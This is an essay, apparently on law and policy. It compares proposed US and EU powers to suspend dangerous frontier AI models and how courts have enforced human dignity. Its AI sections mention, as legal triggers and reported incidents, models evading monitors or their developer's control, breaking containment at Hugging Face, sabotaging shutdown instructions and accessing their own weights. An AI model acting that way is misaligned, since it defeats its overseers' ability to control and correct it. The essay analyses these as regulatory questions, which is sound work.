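The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is weak because it applies the timing to the risk instead of the harm. A model that might help somebody release a pathogen in five years arguably poses a present risk. On this reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend any model that posed a catastrophic risk. A judge would probably try to give the word some meaning, but the definition offers little help.

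American mining law has a better definition, under which a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. An AI law could likewise treat a danger as imminent if the harm might happen before the developer could install adequate safeguards. Officials would still have to predict harm, but only over the period needed to install those safeguards.

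The bill's technical requirements are also easy to avoid. If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before making a final finding. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them no assessment is required.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without defending the evidence to a judge. The June restrictions lasted 18 days. A similar suspension under this bill could end before any ordinary court review, although the developer and Congress would receive a written basis for the order. The Secretary could not simply repeat the order, because a second provisional order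 would require materially different facts.

The sponsors tried to stop officials from bypassing this procedure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill expressly applies that limit to the President. But the government could argue that the limit did not apply because it was restricting the model for a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, the usual purpose of export controls. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be difficult if the order was secret.

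### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge first

In October, news leaked that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft, the AEGIS Act. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, as under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, but could not suspend it on its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft expressly prohibits every other federal department, agency and officer from doing so.

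The draft uses California's figures for casualties and damage. According to the same report, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If that is right, the court could not suspend a model for helping people make nerve gas, although the FRONTIER Act would cover that case.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the agency's head would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to this judgement. The draft would also direct the judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but not what might happen if the model kept running. Calvin thought this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model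 than it is under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators, because unlicensed evaluators might compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit. He also gave the best argument for Anthropic's approach, which is that a President who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency power, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit it.

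Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. He compared the draft with the law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said Anthropic was willing to reconsider the thresholds, which it had taken from California.

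Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He also argued that the Hugging Face breach would trigger nothing under the draft because it did not cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. This overstates the problem. The test for blocking a model is the risk of such harm, so a model could be blocked before any harm occurred. Cimino also said that the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

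American safety law lets some officials act on their own and requires others to go to court. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected area. In most other workplaces, the government has to ask a federal judge, who can issue an order without hearing the employer, but only for five days. Involving a judge therefore doesn't always mean a long delay. The harder problem is evaluating the evidence in that time. A judge can easily understand a collapsing trench from photographs, but specialists may need weeks to evaluate evidence that a model can evade its monitors.

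Anthropic's own June framework includes a compromise in which the agency could impose an emergency restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. For example, Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would protect the public during the first days, when waiting could be most dangerous, and remove the FRONTIER Act's 45-day period without ordinary court review.

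Cimino also said that the draft doesn't replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. That seems to conflict with the reported rule that only a judge can order a suspension. If he is right, the draft would still allow the method the government used against Anthropic in June.

### Who can overrule a decision to do nothing?

Both designs protect a developer against a reckless official better than they protect the public against a passive one. The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so the Secretary could ignore a verifier's warning. Congress would hear about every order, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about warnings the Secretary rejects. The bill would let state attorneys general sign up to receive referrals, but would not give them the power to suspend the model. Federal workplace safety law guards better against inaction,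 because workers at risk can sue to make the Labor Secretary go to court over an imminent danger if the Secretary arbitrarily refuses.

States could also make this decision, but both proposals would limit their power. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. According to Calvin, Anthropic's draft would go further and apparently stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part to make clear that states keep an important role, including in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

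Some supporters of federal regulation worry more about overriding state laws than about the emergency powers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

### Where the bills stand

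The FRONTIER Act is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. Lori Trahan, its main Democratic sponsor, was reworking it by the end of that month and might continue without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only less strict state laws, and would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors.

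No member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft by early November, when *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) described it as early and private. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN cites a report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models. The new version was still a draft in October.

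### Should officials write the threshold as well?

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department set capability thresholds, after consulting developers, academics and security experts, and designate the models that meet them. Developers of those models would have seven days to report dangerous activity, such as an attempt to resist shutdown or evidence that a model could speed up the development of more powerful AI. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

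Delegation is sensible here because crossing the threshold mainly leads to a report. It would be much more dangerous if it included the power to ban models, because the department that issued June's unexplained order could then choose both the rule and which models it applies to.

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, took the opposite approach and wrote the triggers into their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down a system after certain incidents, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Others, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, require no injury.

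A court could apply these triggers more easily than "imminent catastrophic risk", because they describe events that have already happened. An investigator can check the logs to see whether a model disabled its monitor. But one trigger, pursuing a goal the developer never intended, is so broad that it might cover the visa applications. The bill partly deals with this by requiring a proportionate response, so officials might restrict only one feature of the system. The bill covers only systems that earn at least $500 million a year, so a dangerous model that its developer kept for internal use might not be covered.

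### The European route

In the EU, the European Commission makes the decision through its AI Office. It can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if the model is below the compute threshold. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, that a model appears to meet the legal conditions or poses a concrete risk at the European level. The panel can't designate or restrict a model itself, and the Commission can reject its advice. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

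The AI Office can then demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. Before it asks for changes, the office can open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

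If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act sets no separate threshold for these stronger measures, except that they must be "necessary and appropriate". EU law would still require the decision to be proportionate, and the developer could challenge it in the EU's courts. A developer that refused to comply could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

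This route gives outside scientists a formal way to raise an alarm, which a US verifier hired by the developer can't fully replace. It is less suited to an emergency, because the EU's AI Act sets no timetable like the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours and 45 days. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU, so the developer could keep using the model in its American offices.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. A request is an early step and doesn't imply that a developer broke the law. What the office can do depends partly on its staff. The Commission put their number at more than 125 in 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of general-purpose models. The office also handled research, robotics and the rest of the AI Act. A small team of specialists may be enough to read documents, but evaluating several companies'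 models at once would be much harder.

### What can a court do with a claim about the end of the world?

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked an American court to stop the US government from supporting the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until more safety work was done. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists who had studied the question said there was no danger.

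The courts never decided who was right. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it, so its role was too small to require an environmental review. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on different grounds. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue, and added that the destruction of the Earth would not be attributable to the government's failure to write an environmental report.

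Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in the same year. It held that the complainant had to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster, however great the feared harm. This requirement is a useful answer to Pascal's mugging, because a claimant can't make up for missing evidence by predicting a worse catastrophe.

The law professor Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a court could have examined the safety of the Large Hadron Collider without mastering the physics. He saw two main obstacles. Nearly everyone who understood the subject belonged to a profession with a stake in the experiment, and cost-benefit analysis breaks down when one possible outcome is the end of the world. He suggested that judges look at how the experts had reached their conclusion. Judges could ask how secure the underlying theory was, whether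 the work might contain errors, whether the experts had been careless or too trusting, and whether money or loyalty could have influenced them. Johnson also noted that physicists' reasons for thinking such experiments safe had changed as their theories changed.

A judge in an AI case could ask who chose the evaluator and who paid, whether an outsider could repeat the tests, and whether the company rewrote its threshold shortly before a model reached it. Lawyers and accountants deal with such questions all the time. The answers could show that a developer's assurances were unreliable, which might justify an order to pause until someone evaluated the model properly. They could not show that the model was likely to end humanity, since a careless company can still build a harmless model.

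People who sue over AI would also have some advantages over Wagner. His opponents all said that the collider was safe, while several heads of AI companies have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Governments can also bring cases that private citizens can't. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating self-improving models until it can ensure that they share human values. To rule on those requests, the court would have to decide what "adequate" means.

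A developer whose model the Commerce Secretary suspends loses money and can easily show an injury. An ordinary person who thought the Secretary had wrongly left a model running would have a much weaker case, because the extinction they fear would affect everyone. They might lose for the same reason Wagner did.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

Some lawmakers would avoid a threshold by making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Crowell & Moring lists two such proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue when AI agents hack computers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has also promoted liability. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that strict liability apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Victims could recover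 their whole loss from any of the companies responsible.

One advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous, because the court can examine an actual injury. Liability also gives the developer, who knows the system best, a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It applies even to models and companies below every compute and revenue threshold. It works best for accidents such as the Hugging Face breach, where the victim and the responsible company both survive.

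But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and a court awards $13 million for each death, roughly the value that US agencies use in safety rules. The number of deaths that would bankrupt it is

$500 billion ÷ $13 million ≈ 38,000

After that, further deaths cost the company nothing, so it would have the same financial reason to prevent an accident that killed 38,000 people as one that killed everyone. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit somewhat, but no insurer could cover the loss of eight billion lives, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue or collect damages.

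Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company had risked. The company would then pay for extinction risk while there was still somebody to pay. If a near miss had carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the extra damages would be

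0.000001 × 8 billion × $13 million ≈ $104 billion

If the chance had been one in ten million, the damages would be about $10 billion. A judge or jury would have no reliable way to choose between these figures, so this kind of liability still depends on a probability that nobody can measure. It also applies only after a warning accident, and gradual disempowerment might involve no accident and no injured person to bring a case.

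## How did courts make human dignity enforceable without a measure?

Judges have enforced human dignity for decades, although it has no unit of measurement and courts have never agreed on a definition. They have relied on it to strike down statutes, uphold a ban on a game and make governments compensate prisoners. They have mostly done this by deciding, case by case, which ways of treating people are unacceptable. Some of their rulings conflict, and Canada's Supreme Court abandoned dignity as a test for discrimination after nine years.

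### Article 1 and the object formula

Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. The drafters had in mind the denial of fundamental rights under the Nazis, as Bittner explains in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*. Parliament can limit many other rights by statute, including the right to life, but not dignity. Another article forbids constitutional amendments that would affect the principles in Article 1.

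A right without exceptions needs narrow boundaries, or the state could hardly govern. In the 1950s the legal scholar Günter Dürig proposed such a boundary, drawing on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Under Dürig's "object formula", the state violates dignity when it reduces a human being to a mere object.

The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula but soon found it too broad. In a 1970 case about secret telephone tapping, the majority pointed out that people are often objects of the law, since they must obey it whether they want to or not. It asked instead whether the treatment called into question a person's standing as a subject, and it upheld the tapping. Three judges applied the same formula and dissented, because they thought the state did treat people as objects if it spied on them secretly and gave them no access to a court.

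### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. He landed safely, but the incident, together with the attacks of 11 September 2001, led Germany to pass the Aviation Security Act. One clause let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack.

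Six people who flew often challenged the clause. The German Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, accepted their complaint because it was unreasonable to make them wait until they were on a hijacked plane. It declared the clause void on two grounds. The first was that the Basic Law did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, a limit the court relaxed in 2012. The second was that the clause violated human dignity, and that part of the ruling still stands.

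The judges started from the right to life, which Parliament may limit only in ways that respect dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can't escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. If the air force shoots the plane down, the state also treats them as objects, because it kills them to save others and decides alone whether they live.

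Supporters of the clause argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts this risk, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others said the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains, and that officials could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. It also rejected the claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it openly treated people as things. The government has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but the court held that it may use only constitutional means.

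Doubts about the facts strengthened the case against the clause. A pilots' association told the court that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside another aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. The judges thought it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that they would have rejected the clause even with better information.

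The court held, however, that shooting down a plane with only hijackers aboard would respect their dignity, because the state would hold them responsible for their own choice, which they could reverse by turning away. In that scenario, the judges weighed the hijackers' lives against the lives they threatened, as courts weigh most rights against competing interests.

They did no such weighing for the passengers. Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 innocent people aboard is heading for a stadium of 50,000. A rule that minimised deaths would favour shooting it down. Under the court's reasoning, the state may not do so, whether the stadium holds 50,000 people or 500. The court needed no measure because it prohibited a type of act rather than limiting an amount of harm.

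A weakness in this reasoning is that the air force would not, strictly speaking, be using the passengers as a means, because the missile would protect the stadium just as well if the cabin were empty. The court can reply that its formula is broader than Kant's, and that the state denies people's equal worth whenever it deliberately kills them for others' benefit. But the people in the stadium have equal worth too, so the ruling depends on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which the object formula doesn't include.

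Some lawyers had also argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The court did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents, not attacks that threatened the survival of the state.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar law in 2008, also relying partly on dignity. Germany's defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said in 2007 that he would give the order anyway in an emergency. The German ruling had not settled whether a minister who did so would be guilty of a crime.

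### Laser games and dwarf-throwing

The passengers in the aircraft case had no choice about what happened to them. Courts have found it harder to agree about people who choose to take part in something others consider degrading.

In 1994 the authorities in Bonn ordered the company Omega to stop running games in which players fired lasers at sensors on one another's jackets, with a penalty of 10,000 marks for each further game. Germany's Federal Administrative Court agreed that "playing at killing" offended human dignity, though it did not think the players degraded their opponents. It was concerned that the game might encourage an attitude that denies other people's right to respect, and it held that nobody could waive dignity for entertainment. The object formula is little help here, because the court could not point to anyone whom the game had turned into an object.

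Omega's supplier was British, and the game was legal in Britain, so the ban restricted trade within the EU. The European Court of Justice still upheld the ban in its 2004 *Omega* judgment, which Trüe reproduces in *Introduction to EU Law*. A member state may restrict services to protect public policy if there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society and no milder measure would do. The court accepted dignity as such an interest and held that member states need not share one view of how to protect it. The ban was narrow enough because Omega could still offer games with fixed targets.

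The European judges checked that German courts had applied a real constitutional principle and that the ban went no further than the principle required. They never said whether laser games offend dignity. A company could therefore lawfully sell a game in Britain that it could not run in Bonn.

French judges disagreed about Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who worked as a stuntman. From July 1991 he earned his living in bars and discotheques, where customers threw him onto a mattress while he wore a helmet, padding and a harness with handles. The interior ministry told local authorities to stop the shows, but a court in Versailles ruled for Wackenheim in 1992, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *France’s ‘Flying Dwarf’ Wins Court’s Support*.

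France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, took the opposite view in 1995. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have a duty to protect. A mayor could therefore ban the shows even though Wackenheim had agreed to them and wore protective equipment.

Wackenheim took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He argued that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the committee found no violation. It considered the ban "not abusive but necessary", The Independent reported. It also rejected his discrimination claim because dwarfs were the only people anyone was likely to throw, according to IOL's *UN cuts short dwarf's war on tossing law*.

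*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a conflict between two ideas of human rights, one centred on dignity and the other on people's power to decide for themselves. The conflict also exists within dignity itself. The German court based its ruling on hijacked aircraft partly on the belief that people are free to shape their own lives. By that standard, the French state showed Wackenheim little respect when it overruled his choice of work. Defenders of the ban can answer that the shows encouraged customers to see all dwarfs as things to throw, including those who had never agreed to be thrown. Both sides could sincerely appeal to dignity, so the word alone could not settle which was right.

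### Canada's experiment

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality without discrimination, but not every legal distinction is discriminatory. For example, a law that denies driving licences to ten-year-olds distinguishes by age, and few people object. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada tried to use dignity to separate harmless distinctions from discriminatory ones.

Nancy Law's husband died when she was 30. Under the Canada Pension Plan, a surviving spouse who was under 35, able-bodied and without dependent children got no survivor's pension until 65. Between 35 and 45, the plan cut the pension by 1/120 for every month that the spouse was short of 45. Somebody widowed on their fortieth birthday therefore lost

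60 months × 1/120 = 1/2

of the full pension. Law argued that this was age discrimination.

The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Law v. MEI* (1999), said judges should ask whether a law treats the claimant differently, whether it does so on a ground such as age, race or sex, and whether the difference is discriminatory in substance. The last question was about dignity. To answer it, judges were to consider factors including whether the claimant's group already suffered disadvantage or prejudice, how well the law matched people's real needs, whether it helped a group that was worse off, and how important the affected interest was. They had to take the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the claimant's position.

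Law lost her case. The court reasoned that the rule did not imply that younger widows were less worthy of respect, because they generally have more time to find work and rebuild their finances.

The four factors did not make the results predictable. In *Gosselin* (2002), the court considered a Quebec scheme that had paid most welfare claimants under 30 about $170 a month unless they joined training or work programmes. Older claimants received $466. Five judges found no discrimination, partly because they saw the programmes as a way to help young people become independent. Four thought a reasonable person forced to live on so little would feel demeaned. *Welfare Rights in Canadian and German Constitutional Law* examines how the judges framed dignity differently while applying the same test.

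Leckey (2005), in *Embodied Dignity*, accused the court of using dignity to excuse laws that imposed material disadvantage and would have failed even a simpler test of equal treatment. He thought the judges had turned dignity into a matter of feelings and neglected people's physical needs. The Women's Court of Canada, a project in which feminist lawyers and academics rewrite equality judgments, reached the opposite result in Nancy Law's case and warned that dignity could become a cover for "judicial timidity". But the rewritten judgment's author also thought critics had condemned the idea too hastily, and tried to give it more content, according to York University's *The Women's Court of Canada* (2009).

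The Supreme Court retreated in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The government had given three Aboriginal bands the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours. Commercial fishers, mostly non-Aboriginal, fished in protest and claimed racial discrimination. The court upheld the licence because the Charter allows programmes that aim to help disadvantaged groups.

That was enough to decide the case, but the judges also reconsidered the dignity test. York University's *R v Kapp* (2008) reports that they called dignity "an abstract and subjective notion" that was difficult to apply even with the four factors, and acknowledged that it had become an extra burden on people claiming equality. From then on, courts asked whether a distinction created a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping.

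The test failed partly because claimants who had already shown unequal treatment on a protected ground also had to show that the treatment demeaned them. In its 1999 judgment, the court had tried to keep this burden light by saying that claimants would often need no special evidence, but in practice the requirement gave governments another way to win. In the German aircraft case, by contrast, the passengers did not have to prove that they would feel humiliated.

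The argument continued after the court dropped the word "dignity" from its equality test. In *Fraser* (2020), two dissenting judges sharply criticised "substantive equality", the broader idea on which the new approach relied. Canadian courts also kept using dignity in other areas of law. In *Bissonnette* (2022), the court unanimously struck down a law that let judges impose consecutive 25-year periods without parole for multiple murders. It held that a sentence with no realistic prospect of parole was incompatible with human dignity.

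### A payment lawmakers had to calculate

German judges have also applied dignity to welfare payments. In 2005 Germany introduced a new benefit for unemployed people, commonly called Hartz IV, which at first paid a single adult €345 a month. Claimants argued that this was too little to live on with dignity.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* recognised a right to a subsistence minimum that covers physical survival and some participation in social, cultural and political life. Egidy explains in *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum* that the right comes from the dignity clause combined with Article 20, which makes Germany a welfare state. Dignity is the reason the state owes everyone this minimum, but it doesn't determine the amount in euros. The judges left the amount to Parliament, asked only whether it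 was obviously too low, and decided that it was not.

The German Federal Constitutional Court required lawmakers to calculate people's needs openly, using reliable figures and plausible methods. The court accepted the officials' starting point, a survey of what poor households spend. But the officials had then deducted money for items such as furs and gliders without checking whether poor people bought any, and had left out education entirely. They had also set the payment for a young child at 60% of the adult rate, or €207, without studying what children need.

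The German Federal Constitutional Court kept the old payments in force and gave Parliament until the end of 2010 to replace them. The new calculation raised the adult rate by only €5, from €359 to €364. The ruling mainly helped claimants by letting them see how the government had reached its figure and challenge each step. They did challenge the new rates, and in 2014 the court upheld them but warned lawmakers to watch costs such as electricity.

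Dignity has sometimes led the court to a firmer limit. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012* held that cash benefits for asylum seekers were evidently insufficient, because the government had not changed them since 1993, although prices had risen by more than 30%. The judges ordered higher payments until Parliament passed a new law. In 2019 the court decided that the state could cut unemployment benefit by 30% when someone refused work without good reason, but could not, on the available evidence, cut it by 60% or stop it altogether.

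### Three square metres

The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment", but the ban does not mention dignity. The European Court of Human Rights holds that treatment can be degrading if it shows a lack of respect for a person's dignity. Governments must therefore keep prisoners in conditions compatible with dignity, and lack of money is no excuse.

In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the court had to decide how little space is degrading. Kristijan Muršić, who was serving a sentence for robbery and theft, had shared crowded cells in Bjelovar Prison. One measured 22.88 square metres, including a toilet of about 1.9. The court excludes the toilet but counts the floor under the furniture, so the space per prisoner was

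with eight prisoners: (22.88 − 1.9) ÷ 8 ≈ 2.62 square metres

with seven prisoners: (22.88 − 1.9) ÷ 7 ≈ 3.00 square metres

The exact result for seven is just under 3. If the court had counted the toilet, it would have been about 3.27.

The judges refused to decide such cases by square metres alone. But they held that giving a prisoner less than 3 square metres in a shared cell creates a "strong presumption" of a violation. The government can normally rebut it only by showing that the shortfall was brief, occasional and minor, that the prisoner had enough freedom and activities outside the cell, and that the prison was generally decent. If the prisoner had between 3 and 4 square metres, there must also be other problems, such as poor ventilation or little outdoor exercise, and the prisoner must show them.

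Muršić had spent 50 days with 2.62 square metres of space or less, including 27 in a row. The court found a violation for those 27 days and awarded him €1,000. By ten votes to seven, it found no violation for the other 23, because the periods were short and he could leave his cell for several hours a day.

Dignity explains why space matters, but the court took the figure of 3 square metres from its earlier judgments, not from dignity, and kept it for consistency. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee recommends 4 square metres, the Red Cross suggests 3.4, and national standards in Europe range from 4 in Albania to 12 in Switzerland. Three of the dissenting judges agreed that a numerical starting point was unavoidable but thought 3 was too low.

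The presumption also leaves some results hard to reconcile. In an earlier case, the court had found no violation when a prisoner had about 2 square metres for 19 days. One crude way to compare the two cases is to multiply the shortfall by the number of days:

Muršić: 0.38 × 27 ≈ 10

earlier prisoner: 1 × 19 = 19

By this measure the earlier prisoner was worse off, yet only Muršić won. The court could reply that other conditions matter and that no formula captures them, but without a formula it is harder for a prison governor to know when conditions become unlawful.

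Even so, the figure makes the right easier to enforce. Anyone with a tape measure can check a cell. Once a prisoner shows that the cell was too small, the government, which has the records, must justify the conditions. Claimants in Canada had to make the difficult argument about dignity themselves, but at the European court in Strasbourg, a simple measurement shifts most of that argument to the state.

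### Does the word add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of clearer principles. She thinks that doctors who say they respect patients' dignity mean that they obtain consent, keep confidences and avoid discrimination and abuse, and that ethicists could therefore drop the word without losing anything.

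Macklin's criticism fits the prison cases fairly well. The Convention already bans degrading treatment, and judges could probably have reached the 3-metre rule without mentioning dignity. Her criticism fits the aircraft case badly. The German right to life allows exceptions by statute, so on its own it might not have stopped Parliament from authorising the shooting down of the aircraft. The dignity clause has no exceptions, so the court refused to weigh the passengers' lives against others. Wackenheim's case is also difficult for Macklin, because the French court used dignity to override his consent. Dignity clearly meant something other than autonomy there, though she could say that this made the word dangerous as well as vague.

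The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden compared judgments from many countries in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008). He found that they share a minimum core: every human being has intrinsic worth, other people must respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of the individual. Beyond this core, he found that judges disagree about what dignity requires, and that the concept gives them no common principle for deciding cases. He thinks it still helps them interpret general human rights in ways that suit local conditions.

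*Omega* illustrates McCrudden's point. German and British authorities could share the core idea of dignity and still disagree about a laser game, because that idea does not settle whether pretending to kill a willing opponent denies that person's worth. The core idea rules out slavery and torture much more clearly. Judges can reason from these clear wrongs to other cases, but their conclusions become less predictable as the cases become less similar.

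Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defended dignity in his 2009 Tanner Lectures, *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*. The word once referred to high rank, such as a nobleman's, which carried legal privileges and protections. Waldron argues that modern law has extended this rank to everyone. Dyzenhaus (2019) similarly argues that all human beings belong to a single class and are moral equals before the law. On this account, much of dignity's content is already in ordinary legal practice. Courts let accused people answer the charge, require reasons for punishment, and expect people to understand and follow rules without constant force.

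Treating dignity as a rank is a good answer to the claim that dignity is empty, because a rank can be real even if nobody can define it in a sentence. Lawyers learnt what a duke's rank involved from the rights that came with it. But a list of rights is less help with a new question. A judge can't work out whether a cell needs 3 or 4 square metres from the fact that a prisoner has the same rank as everyone else, so somebody still has to choose the number and defend it.

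## Does the experience with human dignity carry over to existential risk?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI because they offend human dignity, and it regulates the most capable models because of systemic risk, the nearest term in EU law to existential risk. Comparing these two sets of rules is a practical way to find out which of the courts' methods would still work for existential risk.

### Dignity in the AI Act

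The Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable. A regulator could do little with that aim alone. Article 5 is more useful because it prohibits particular practices. DATUREX's *Recital 28* (2024), which reproduces part of the preamble, explains that manipulative, exploitative and controlling uses of AI contradict "respect for human dignity", among other values. One banned practice is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in unrelated parts of their lives. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31*, such systems may violate the right to dignity.

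Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these bans, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports. An investigator only has to show that the company did something on the list of banned practices. They don't have to work out how much dignity a social score takes away, because legislators made that judgement when they wrote the list.

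In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies them partly by the victims' dignity. A company may not release a system intended for making such material. It also may not release any other system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or capabilities and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably.

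This dignity rule works much like a capability threshold. An investigator can test a system before it has harmed anyone, and another laboratory can repeat the test. But the law sets no pass mark, so courts will have to decide what "reliably" means. If users made a million prohibited requests a day, a system that blocked 99.9% of them would still produce 1,000 images a day.

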